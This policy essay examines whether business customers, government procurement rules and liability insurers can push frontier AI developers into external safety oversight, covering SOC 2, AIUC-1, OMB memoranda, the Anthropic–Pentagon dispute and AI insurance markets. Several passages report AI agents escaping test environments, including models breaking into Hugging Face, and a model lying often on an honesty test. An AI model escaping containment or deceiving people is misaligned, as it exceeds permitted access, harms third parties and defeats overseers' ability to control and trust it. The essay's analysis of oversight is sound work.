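Surveys suggest that most companies do not yet ask suppliers detailed questions about AI. In September 2025 the ethics consultancy Ethisphere, working with the software company SpeakUp and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, published data on 136 organisations. Sneider reports that 84% of their ethics and compliance teams were responsible for risks from suppliers, but only 15% mentioned AI in their supplier code of conduct, and only 14% had audited at least half their suppliers.

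The three firms sell services to companies that worry about compliance, so they benefit from reporting a gap. Their measure is also crude, because a clause about AI in a code of conduct might cover only customer data, and a company without one might negotiate strict terms in each contract. The National Association of Corporate Directors had less of a sales motive for its 2025 survey of 201 directors. More than 62% said they set aside time for AI at board meetings, which indicates that they pay attention to AI but not what they would require of a supplier.

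Demand for ISO/IEC 42001 certification is equally hard to measure. Sneider estimates that only 300 to 500 organisations held it in early 2026 and says buyers do not yet widely require it. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, writes that it is becoming a practical requirement but found no verified figure for its adoption. Sneider predicts 70% of buyers will require evidence of AI governance by 2027, but does not explain how the 15% in the Ethisphere survey would grow so quickly.

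Meanwhile, Sweeney cites a 2026 survey of 1,303 people by the research company Gartner, in which 85% of the heads of business functions planned to spend more on AI that year. These surveys asked different people different questions, so they cannot show that the same companies were buying more while checking little. But nothing in them suggests that doubts about suppliers were reducing demand.

Purchases are better evidence than surveys of what customers will give up for safety. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The models are cheap, easy to customise and good enough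 for the work.

The chairs regard the trend as a security risk, so they had good reason to choose striking examples. The trend also does not prove that these companies ignore safety. A food delivery company might reasonably conclude that its customer service software will never help anyone build a weapon. Outsiders can examine a downloadable model more thoroughly than a closed one because they have its internals, but they still learn little about how the developer tested it, and nobody can recall the model once it is released. If buyers choose such models on price and quality, a developer gains little business from them by opening its laboratory to evaluators.

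Forlini found that businesses mainly saw the security incidents of 2026, in which AI agents escaped from test environments, as another threat to their data, since a misbehaving model might copy or publish confidential files. Many responded by trying to depend less on the leading developers. They talked of "sovereign AI", which can mean anything from running an open model in a company's own cloud to owning the chips. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the consultancy Optiv, described this as "trading control for responsibility", because the customer then has to manage the risks itself.

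Moving to an open model directly remedies the risk these customers fear most, because it keeps their data in-house. This works whether or not an external evaluator has examined the developer, so customers who fear this risk will not necessarily demand external oversight.

TechTarget's *The AI safety crunch and how enterprises should deal with it* (2026) reports that Gartner analyst Lauren Kornutick advised companies not to wait for national regulation and to include an independent assessment when choosing suppliers. Such demand from customers could give AI developers a commercial reason to cooperate with external oversight. But her advice doesn't show that companies are already doing this. The idea also came from new state laws, so if many companies follow it, the change will be partly due to legislation.

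### SOC 2 as a precedent

The history of SOC 2 is the best reason to think that this could change. No general law requires a software company to have a SOC 2 report. Business customers began to ask for one, suppliers found that having it shortened negotiations, and suppliers now normally need one to sell to large companies. Harvey quotes Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, as saying, "We need a SOC 2 for AI agents."

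Asking suppliers for SOC 2 reports worked partly because a standard questionnaire makes a supplier's silence obvious, which is one of the conditions for unravelling. Once the form includes "Do you have a SOC 2 report?", a supplier without one has to write "no" and explain why. A question about outside tests for dangerous capabilities could work the same way, and adding it would take almost no effort.

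The answer would matter less to the buyer, though, because the severe risks of AI fall mostly on strangers, whereas a payroll company that leaks records harms its own customers. An AI developer's customer might still worry about a scandal or about losing a supplier it relies on, but these are weaker motives than protecting its own files.

Business customers also have fewer AI developers to choose from than payroll suppliers. Only a handful of developers offer the most capable models, so a customer that needs one of those models has less power to make demands. The retention dispute suggests that it still has some power, at least when a rival is willing to offer what it wants.

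A SOC 2 audit also interferes little with a company's normal business. An auditor can examine six months of records after the fact, using well-established ideas about passwords, backups and access. An evaluation for severe risks has to happen before a launch, and its methods are much less settled.

Even if a copy of SOC 2 succeeded in AI, its audits might be shallow. Zeltser describes auditors competing for repeat business and says that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The same competition in frontier safety might make AAL-1 audits common and leave no market for AAL-3 audits.

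### Three questions about customers

Business customers ask for outside checks, and OpenAI and Anthropic meet this demand with SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. There is much less evidence that customers ask for outside checks on severe risks. There seems to be no public example of a frontier developer winning or losing a business contract because of an outside safety evaluation, though this may have happened unnoticed because most contracts are confidential. But a change to data storage caused a public row almost at once, and nothing similar has followed a missing or critical evaluation.

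The AIUC-1 standard could lead business customers to ask AI developers for outside testing of severe risks. Certificate holders already need the developer's test results on weapons and cyberattacks, and AIUC updates the standard every quarter. If AIUC began to require that an outside evaluator produce or confirm those results, every company seeking a certificate would have to request them from its model supplier. This is speculative, but developers would then hear from many customers a request that few now make individually.

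AIUC-1 certification would probably not delay a model's launch. The xAI coding model, for example, lied often on the MASK test. A company that built a certified agent on it might have discovered the problem through AIUC-1's quarterly outside tests for deceptive answers, but only after xAI had released the model. To make xAI wait, enough customers would have had to refuse the model until an evaluator approved it. Businesses that worry about continuity have a reason not to want this, because giving an evaluator the power to hold back a model adds another way their supply could be interrupted.

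## Governments as customers

Businesses that buy chatbots have little reason to pay to protect strangers. Governments have more reason, because many of those strangers are their citizens and they would have to respond if a terrorist built a weapon with a model's help. Governments could therefore demand tests that business customers leave out. By late 2026, the US federal government was making demands of its AI suppliers, but these concerned political bias and military use.

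### How a condition of sale would work

An agency could require outside testing in its invitation to bid. Each supplier would submit a report from an approved evaluator, and the contract would require a new report before the supplier switched to a new model. The agency could cancel the contract if the supplier didn't provide that report. It would have to decide in advance who approves evaluators and how much access evaluators need. Otherwise, suppliers could meet the requirement with the cheapest test available.

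An oversight requirement in a government contract is stronger than a voluntary pledge but narrower than a general law. A developer that violates the requirement can lose the contract, whereas breaking a pledge, such as the White House accord on hiring auditors, risks embarrassment. The requirement binds only companies that want the government's business, so a developer can avoid it by selling elsewhere.

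When a government customer has a model evaluated, other customers could benefit too, because developers often sell the same underlying model to everyone. If an evaluator working for a health ministry finds a fault and the developer fixes it, banks and schools that use the model also get the fix. Other customers benefit less when the government buys a version adapted for its own use.

### What the buying rules require

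In the United States, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to buy technology. In April 2025 it issued two memoranda, M-25-21 on using AI and M-25-22 on buying it. The White House's announcement (2025) emphasized buying AI faster and quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the office of the federal chief information officer, who blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes."

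M-25-21 directs agencies to test "high-impact" AI, such as a system that helps decide who receives a public benefit, before they rely on it. An agency that cannot see inside a model may use black-box testing, which means sending queries and studying the answers. The agency does this testing as a customer, to check whether the system suits its own purpose.

In December 2025, OMB director Vought (2025) issued a third memorandum, M-26-04, titled *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It set out two principles for the language models that agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" means, among other things, that a model answers factual questions truthfully. "Ideological neutrality" is meant to keep political agendas out of its answers. Suppliers seeking federal contracts must measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's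 *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. In May 2026 guidance, the Department of Energy (2026) treated both principles as something agencies must enforce when they buy.

None of the three memoranda makes an outside evaluation for severe risks a condition of sale. A model could pass a test of political neutrality and still give useful advice on making a pathogen. The suppliers also measure political bias themselves, so even for bias the government relies largely on what they report.

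M-26-04 is still encouraging in that the federal government can evidently tell developers to measure some property of a model and write that demand into its buying rules within a few months. Agencies had until 11 March 2026, three months after the memorandum, to revise their purchasing policies, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The government could do the same for weapons risk, although a useful test would take longer to design and would need outside evaluators.

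The EU's code of practice covers models offered on the European market, whether or not a public body buys them. Britain relies on UK AISI's agreements with developers rather than on government purchasing. In the United States, CAISI examines models for severe risks, but other federal agencies can buy them without asking for the results.

Defence purchasing has moved in another direction. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. The instruction targeted the limits suppliers place on military use of their AI and led to a public fight with Anthropic.

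### The two uses Anthropic refused

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, and Anthropic says it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. The company signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

The dispute began that autumn, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to an internal platform called GenAI.mil. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or to build autonomous weapons. The Pentagon asked the company to replace that clause with permission for "all lawful uses", according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Pentagon can’t ban Anthropic’s AI models* (2026).

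Anthropic loosened other terms for national security work but kept these two limits. It said AI was not yet reliable enough to use safely in autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

Around this time Hegseth also proposed obtaining Anthropic's technology under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs. Instead, on 27 February, he publicly ordered the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label that lets the government shut out a company whose products might expose it to spying or sabotage. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Huamani (2026) reports in *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for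 ‘arrogance,’ and that’s illegal* that within hours OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon.

The formal notice reached Anthropic on 4 March. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with the company, began removing Claude from its systems and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by calling the company a danger while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months.

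### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco (federal district court) | Washington (D.C. Circuit appeals court) |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
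| Early ruling | Designation suspended, 26 March | Suspension refused, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |
| What came next | An expected government appeal | Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court, 13 October |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. "The empty invocation of national security is not a blank check," she wrote (quoted in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, Weinger, 2026). She noted that officials had kept discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model, which made little sense if they believed the company might sabotage its own software.

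Besides the Pentagon, her ruling covered eight other agencies that had ordered a stop to the use of Anthropic's products. They included the Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of much of the federal government. The government won on the same claim for five more bodies, including NASA and the Department of Commerce, because the evidence did not show that they had issued final orders, according to MeriTalk.

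The Washington court reached the opposite conclusion about the other designation. In an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas, the majority held that Hegseth had acted reasonably, and it rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

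The San Francisco victory did not make Anthropic a Pentagon supplier again, because the second designation still stands. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full appeals court would agree to rehear the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed panels that had sided with the executive.

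Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not oblige the Pentagon to buy its models. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so long as it followed the law. By June the Pentagon had moved about two-thirds of its work away from Anthropic's models, and its technology chief said that models from OpenAI and Google were replacing them with minimal disruption.

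### The government's case

The Pentagon mainly argues that a military cannot depend on a supplier's permission during an operation. Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It is also reasonable to think that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful weapons an army uses. When the Washington court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a limited financial loss to one company against judges managing the supply of vital technology during an active military conflict.

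The second argument concerns trust. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. According to Lawfare, officials feared that Anthropic had built undisclosed restrictions into Claude or could still access the model after delivery. Lin found that Anthropic had no such back door. She also reasoned that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which would mean opacity alone could not justify singling out one developer. The majority in Washington gave more weight to the breakdown of trust between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

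External oversight is supposed to help buyers who cannot inspect a product and do not trust the seller. An evaluator with white-box access could have searched Claude for hidden restrictions and reported to the Pentagon. This might have eased the Pentagon's worry about such restrictions, although no current test can prove that a model has no hidden behaviour. It would not have addressed the Pentagon's other worry, because Anthropic had declared its two limits openly and the Pentagon objected to the limits themselves.

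### When a buyer punishes restraint

The dispute was about how a customer could use a model, and nobody asked Anthropic to give up outside testing. But an evaluator's findings can lead a developer to set the same kind of limit on use. If outside testers found a model too unreliable to select targets, for example, its developer might forbid that use. A military customer that wanted a model for selecting targets would then have reason to prefer a supplier whose models had undergone less testing.

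Other suppliers could draw this lesson too. Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The company has an interest in saying so, but it was supported in a brief from TechNet and three other technology trade associations, whose members include many firms that might one day want to refuse a customer's demands.

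OpenAI's quick deal resembles the game in which the only careful developer loses business to a rival, though OpenAI was not necessarily careless. The deal shows that the Pentagon could find another supplier on the same day it dropped one, which made its threat much easier to carry out.

If Lin is right, officials in this episode used a procurement power meant for security to punish criticism. Officials with a grudge could misuse an audit requirement in the same way, for instance by choosing a hostile evaluator or rejecting a satisfactory report. A published standard, and an evaluator that neither the agency nor the developer controls, would make such misuse harder.

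### How much money is at stake

Anthropic's Pentagon contract gives a rough idea of the government's leverage as a customer. The company's revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025 and more than $65 billion in July 2026, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. The table assumes, generously, that the Pentagon would have paid the contract's full $200 million in one year. The last column uses an invented figure, 1% of annual revenue, for the cost of delaying a major launch.

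| | Annual revenue rate | Contract as a share of revenue | Cost of a delay at 1% of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | 2.2% | $90 million |
| Early 2026 | $20 billion | 1.0% | $200 million |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | 0.3% | $650 million |

At the end of 2025, keeping the contract would have justified delaying a launch. By July 2026, the delay would have cost more than three times the contract's value. A government loses leverage each year if its purchases don't grow as fast as a developer's other sales.

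These figures are approximate. Weiss Ratings notes that Anthropic may report some sales through cloud companies at full value, while its competitors report a smaller net amount, so the true shares could be somewhat higher. A single contract also understates total federal demand, because other agencies were buying Claude too.

The indirect losses could be much larger than the contract. Anthropic says that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It was suing over the designation when it made this claim, so it had a reason to choose a high figure. But indirect losses are plausible, since a defence contractor might stop using Claude altogether to avoid separating its military work from the rest. Anthropic tried to reassure such customers that the designation applied only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

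Anthropic warns in its share prospectus of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Companies list every risk they can think of in such documents, and this risk has not stopped Anthropic from growing about sevenfold in seven months. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand by October, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, and a smaller developer might have had to give in.

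A government also has powers that ordinary customers lack. Hegseth could threaten to compel supply, and in June Anthropic was arguing against a federal export control on its technology while the Pentagon announced its move to other suppliers (Fortune, 2026). A developer that considers refusing a federal buyer must think about what the same government could do to it as a regulator. This gives both audit conditions and demands to remove safeguards more force than the money alone would.

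### Writing audits into public contracts

Brundage and colleagues want governments to make audits a condition of purchase and to require in public contracts that developers carry explicit insurance against AI-related risks.

An AAL-1 audit would cost at most 0.3% of a $200 million contract, so its scope matters more than its price. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits should cover the whole organisation, including AI systems that a developer uses only internally. Purchasing officers naturally focus on the product, but an agency that followed this advice would also have to check the supplier. Otherwise a developer could present a well-tested chatbot while using agents with much weaker monitoring to work on its next model.

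A condition of sale cannot bind a developer that does not sell to governments, and Brundage and colleagues accept that some developers put little weight on selling products at all. A strict condition might even encourage a developer that expected to fail the audit to stop selling to governments.

### The three questions applied to governments

Governments already use their buying power to influence AI developers. OMB has made political neutrality a requirement for language models, and the Pentagon has dropped a leading supplier over its terms of use. Using this power to obtain outside safety audits is still a proposal.

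Governments have a stronger reason than private buyers to care about severe risks, and some already employ people who can test for them, at CAISI and UK AISI. So far, US procurement rules make no use of this expertise. As a modest first step, agencies could ask whether CAISI or another outside evaluator examined a model before release, and what the developer did about the findings.

Requiring an outside audit as a condition of sale would probably not delay a model's launch, because the developer could release the model to everyone else on schedule and send the government the audit report later. To affect the launch, a government would have to refuse any model released before an outside evaluation was complete. Several governments acting together could make that refusal expensive for developers. Each government would have to go without the newest models for a while, which would be hardest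 for defence ministries that fear falling behind their adversaries.

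## Insurance

A liability insurer pays for harm a model does to third parties, up to the policy's limit, so it has a reason to find out how careful a developer is before agreeing to cover it. Business customers and governments rarely have to pay for such harm. If insurers covered frontier developers on a large scale, they might ask for safety evidence that most customers don't request.

### How an application for cover leads to a test

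Underwriting is how an insurer assesses a risk to decide whether to offer cover, on what conditions and at what price. It starts when a company applies, often because a customer requires proof of insurance or because the company fears lawsuits. The underwriter then asks for evidence. Underwriters at the insurer Beazley now make applicants answer questions about how they govern AI, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

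Evidence about how an AI system performs affects the price of insuring it. Munich Re's aiSure policy pays out if a system does worse than an accuracy or error rate agreed with the customer. Pricing such a policy without testing the system would be reckless. The insurer then learns from claims which precautions reduce losses, and it can change its prices and conditions the following year.

Insurers can also gain from safety investments in ways their customers don't. A homeowner who builds in brick gets nothing for protecting the neighbours, but a company that insures the whole street pays for fewer fires. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that an insurer covering several AI developers would gain in the same way from safety research that helps all of them. Trout works for the insurance start-up AIUC, though the research predates the job.

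Insurance carries a risk of moral hazard, which means people take less care once someone else will pay for the damage. It makes the world safer only if the insurer's inspections and conditions outweigh this effect.

### Why frontier AI is hard to insure

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, surveyed 600 corporate insurance buyers in 2025, and more than 90% saw a need for cover designed for AI. Over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. But the head of the broker CRC Specialty thinks it may take real losses to persuade companies to buy it (Snape, 2026, *It may take real losses to sell AI insurance*).

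When a company does apply, the underwriter struggles to find out what it is insuring. Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model because it is so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re concluded in June 2026 that restricted models leave insurers to "price uncertainty rather than risk." An evaluator that had tested the model could tell the insurer much of what it needs to know. This is probably the best reason to think insurers could one day strengthen external oversight.

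Setting a price is harder still, because there is no typical claim on which to base a premium. A wrong answer from a chatbot cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost $1.5 billion. Claims may also arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. A premium of $12,000 from each company brings in $12 million, which is enough to cover the claims in most years.

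Now suppose that all 1,000 companies use the same model, and the 1% is the chance that it fails for everyone at once. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but it comes as a single $1 billion bill once every 100 years on average. The insurer would need 83 years to collect that much in premiums. Insurers normally manage risk by spreading it across more customers, but that doesn't help here because each new customer makes the bill larger.

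The worst losses from AI could exceed what insurers can pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) puts the most cover any single company can buy at about $20 billion. American property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion available to absorb unexpected losses. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an engineered pandemic could be worse.

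Finally, insurers have little experience to learn from. In October 2026, John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Past claims may also be a poor guide to next year's models.

Trout thinks people make too much of the missing data, because every new risk lacks a loss history and it is much cheaper to test an AI system by attacking it than to do the same to a nuclear reactor. Even a crude premium based on a company's size would rise as the company deployed more AI, which would discourage reckless growth. This argument works well for faults that testers can reproduce, such as data leaks, but it is weaker for a rare disaster whose likelihood depends on criminals' plans or on models that nobody has trained yet.

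### Exclusions and silent policies

Most insurance policies predate modern AI and neither include nor exclude it, which insurers call "silent" cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies, according to a July 2026 report by AIUC and its partners that Rosanes describes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Some people in the industry think such warnings are overblown and help to sell new products, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*, and AIUC sells one such product.

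Insurance policies that don't mention AI lead to disputes over what they cover. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many cyber policies cover attacks by an unauthorised person, or malicious code that a person has deployed. An agent acting on its own may fit neither description, according to Insurance Business' *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage*.

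Some insurers have responded with exclusions, clauses that remove AI-related harm from a policy's coverage. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions. The broadest, form CG 40 47, excludes injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI from general liability policies. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over what the new clauses cover. The insurer W.R. Berkley has proposed going further and refusing any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its coverage over an accusation alone.

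Allen counts more than 60 insurers that have asked state regulators for permission to use AI exclusions, and regulators have approved over 80% of the requests. Approved insurers may not use the exclusions, though. AIG has said it has no current plans to apply its own. A lawyer interviewed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) did not expect to know how widely insurers were using the new clauses until policies came up for renewal.

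Insurance policies that exclude AI, or that cover it only because they don't mention it, do little to support external oversight. An insurer that excludes AI has no reason to inspect it, and one that covers it unintentionally may not realise that it should. Insurers begin to ask for tests when they knowingly agree to pay for losses caused by AI errors.

### Specialist cover for businesses that use AI

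A few insurers have started to do this, mostly for businesses that build products on someone else's model or use AI in their own work.

| Insurer | When it pays | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | An AI system misses an agreed accuracy or error rate | On sale since 2018; Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool before insuring it |
| Armilla | AI performs badly, invents facts or breaks regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
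| Testudo | Someone sues a company over its use of generative AI | Launched January 2026 for medium and large businesses |
| AIUC | An agent invents facts, leaks data, infringes copyright or takes a harmful action | Up to $50 million; the customer must hold AIUC-1 certification |

Allen gives limits for some of these products but no prices. The limits are small compared with the largest lawsuits over AI, which run into billions of dollars.

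AIUC is the clearest example of insurance leading to outside tests, because AIUC-1 requires them. According to Fortune (2025), one of AIUC's founders was an early employee of Anthropic and another was chief operating officer of METR, which evaluates AI models. But AIUC's usual customer is a start-up trying to sell an AI product to a large company, and the tests examine that product rather than the developer whose model it uses.

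Insurers generally find it easier to cover a company that controls its own model. When AXA XL added generative AI to its cyber policy in 2024, it covered companies that develop or run their own models, but not those that only use a service such as ChatGPT. Insurers seem to avoid frontier developers because of the size of the possible losses. These developers would otherwise be attractive customers, since they can show an underwriter everything about their models.

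### What the developers buy

Frontier developers hold ordinary insurance. Trout says they practically need general liability and cyber policies to sell to large companies. They may also have errors and omissions cover, which pays when a product or service is faulty. These policies probably cover many small accidents, but almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures, which are among the disasters people fear most from advanced AI.

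By October 2025, OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. An Aon executive said at the time that the insurance industry did not yet have enough capacity for frontier model providers. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). In the same IPO filing, Anthropic warns investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. It also warns that extra safety testing could weaken its competitive position, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026).

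Developers push some of the remaining risk onto customers. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for intellectual property claims. Anthropic offers comparable terms, but according to its filing, it has also made some promises to cover customers' losses without limit.

OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google, Meta and Microsoft have used captives for years. A captive can be a sensible way to set money aside, but it provides no outside check, because the parent controls the insurer.

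The richest developers may not need an insurer's money. When Trout analysed the industry in 2025, Anthropic was worth about $60 billion, and a $20 billion judgment might have bankrupted it. By October 2026, Anthropic had more than six times that amount on hand. Mowshowitz puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so not all of that money is spare. Still, a company in this position can afford to refuse an insurer whose conditions it dislikes.

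### What a discount is worth

Insurers could charge a company less if it passes an audit. Suppose an insurer charges 2% of the policy's limit and takes 20% off for an audited company (both rates are invented). On AIUC's maximum limit of $50 million, the premium would be $1 million before the discount, and the discount would be $200,000.

The $200,000 discount is worth 4% of sales to a start-up with $5 million of revenue, and might pay for a good part of the certification. By July 2026, Anthropic was earning that amount in less than two minutes. Even an AAL-1 audit would cost a frontier developer more than the discount.

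Larger policies bring larger discounts:

| Limit of the policy | Premium at 2% | 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, AIUC's maximum | $1 million | $200,000 |
| $300 million, OpenAI's reported cover | $6 million | $1.2 million |
| $20 billion, Trout's estimate of the ceiling | $400 million | $80 million |

An $80 million premium discount would pay for any audit Brundage and colleagues describe, but not for a launch delay that cost $650 million, which is 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in July 2026. The premium would have to exceed 16% of the policy's coverage limit for the discount to cover that delay.

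An insurer's power to refuse cover could matter more than its discounts, because a start-up that can't get insurance may lose its biggest customer. But a frontier developer could choose to cover its own losses instead of buying insurance, unless the law or its customers prevented this.

### Boilers, reactors and ransomware

Supporters of insurance often cite industries that insurers made safer. Steam boilers are an early example. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold insurance together with regular inspections, so careless inspections cost it money. In Germany, boiler owners began forming their own inspection associations in the 1860s, and these grew into today's TÜV testing companies. The associations were not insurers, but their members also wanted to prevent explosions. Boilers became safer over time in both countries, but stronger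 materials and new laws also contributed, so it is hard to tell how much inspections helped.

Nuclear power offers better evidence that insurers can estimate a risk that has little history. In the 1970s, American nuclear insurers thought a serious incident would occur about once in 400 reactor-years, or once every four years in a fleet of 100 reactors. The government's estimate was once in 20,000 reactor-years, or once every 200 years for the same fleet. Trout reports that only the insurers' estimate was within the right order of magnitude.

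American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurers, covers some of the risks of nuclear power, and a mutual insurer, owned by its customers, covers others. Both inspect plants and rate their safety. Critical incidents have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout credits insurers with much of the decline. But a government regulator and the industry's own inspectors also oversaw the same plants, so it is uncertain how much the insurers contributed.

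Allen doubts that nuclear insurance would transfer neatly to AI. The United States has about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator, whereas a faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses in every industry. This is a strong objection to copying nuclear insurance for businesses that use AI, but a weaker one for AI developers, because there are even fewer of them than reactors.

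Cyber insurance is the closest precedent and the least encouraging. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws on its record to question whether insurers will make AI safer. According to Allen's summary of their research, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, required little security and enforced their requirements inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which arguably helped finance the criminals. Trout adds that insurers sometimes provided lawyers who stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This reduced the insurer's legal risk but left the company less able to prevent the next attack.

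*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives a more favourable account, crediting insurers' questionnaires and discounts with improving security across many companies. Trout also sees recent progress, as insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second step when logging in. Even on this account, the improvement came some two decades after the first cyber policies in the late 1990s. Frontier AI developers could build many generations of models in that time.

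### The case for compulsory cover

If developers won't choose insurance with demanding conditions, a government could require it. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) argues for such a requirement. Weil, a law professor and a fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, wants insurers to do the checking that other proposals give to certifiers paid by the developers. An insurer that approves a dangerous company has to pay claims if that company causes harm.

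Under Weil's plan, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and make sure that insurers could pay, but it would not need to judge which models were safe. Each policy would cover all of a developer's operations for one year. The insurer would reassess the risk whenever there was a new frontier training run, a decision to release a model's weights or an unexpected jump in capabilities. Insurers would charge more for models they could not evaluate, so developers would have a direct commercial incentive to give outsiders more access.

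Using insurance to encourage cooperation with oversight depends on courts holding developers responsible for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, warn that insurance probably won't work without liability, since an insurer has nothing to pay if its customer owes nothing. Workers' compensation suggests that clear liability can lead insurers to make their customers safer. After American states made employers responsible for injuries at work in the 1910s, insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery must have helped too.

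The main weakness of compulsory insurance is that it covers ordinary accidents better than catastrophes. A developer worth $500 billion could pay victims for only 5% of a $10 trillion disaster. A $20 billion policy would raise that share to 5.2%, so the developer and its insurer would still ignore nearly all of the harm.

Weil accepts that an insurer facing a disaster of this size has no more at stake than a paid auditor. One proposed remedy would make every frontier developer pay a share of the cost of any catastrophe that one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after a reactor accident. Weil also argues that the same precautions often prevent both small and large disasters. Better containment might have stopped OpenAI's models from reaching Hugging Face, and would also help against a model trying to escape human control. This argument is convincing for containment and theft,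 but less so for biological weapons, where a developer could go years without a claim and have little idea how close it had come to a disaster.

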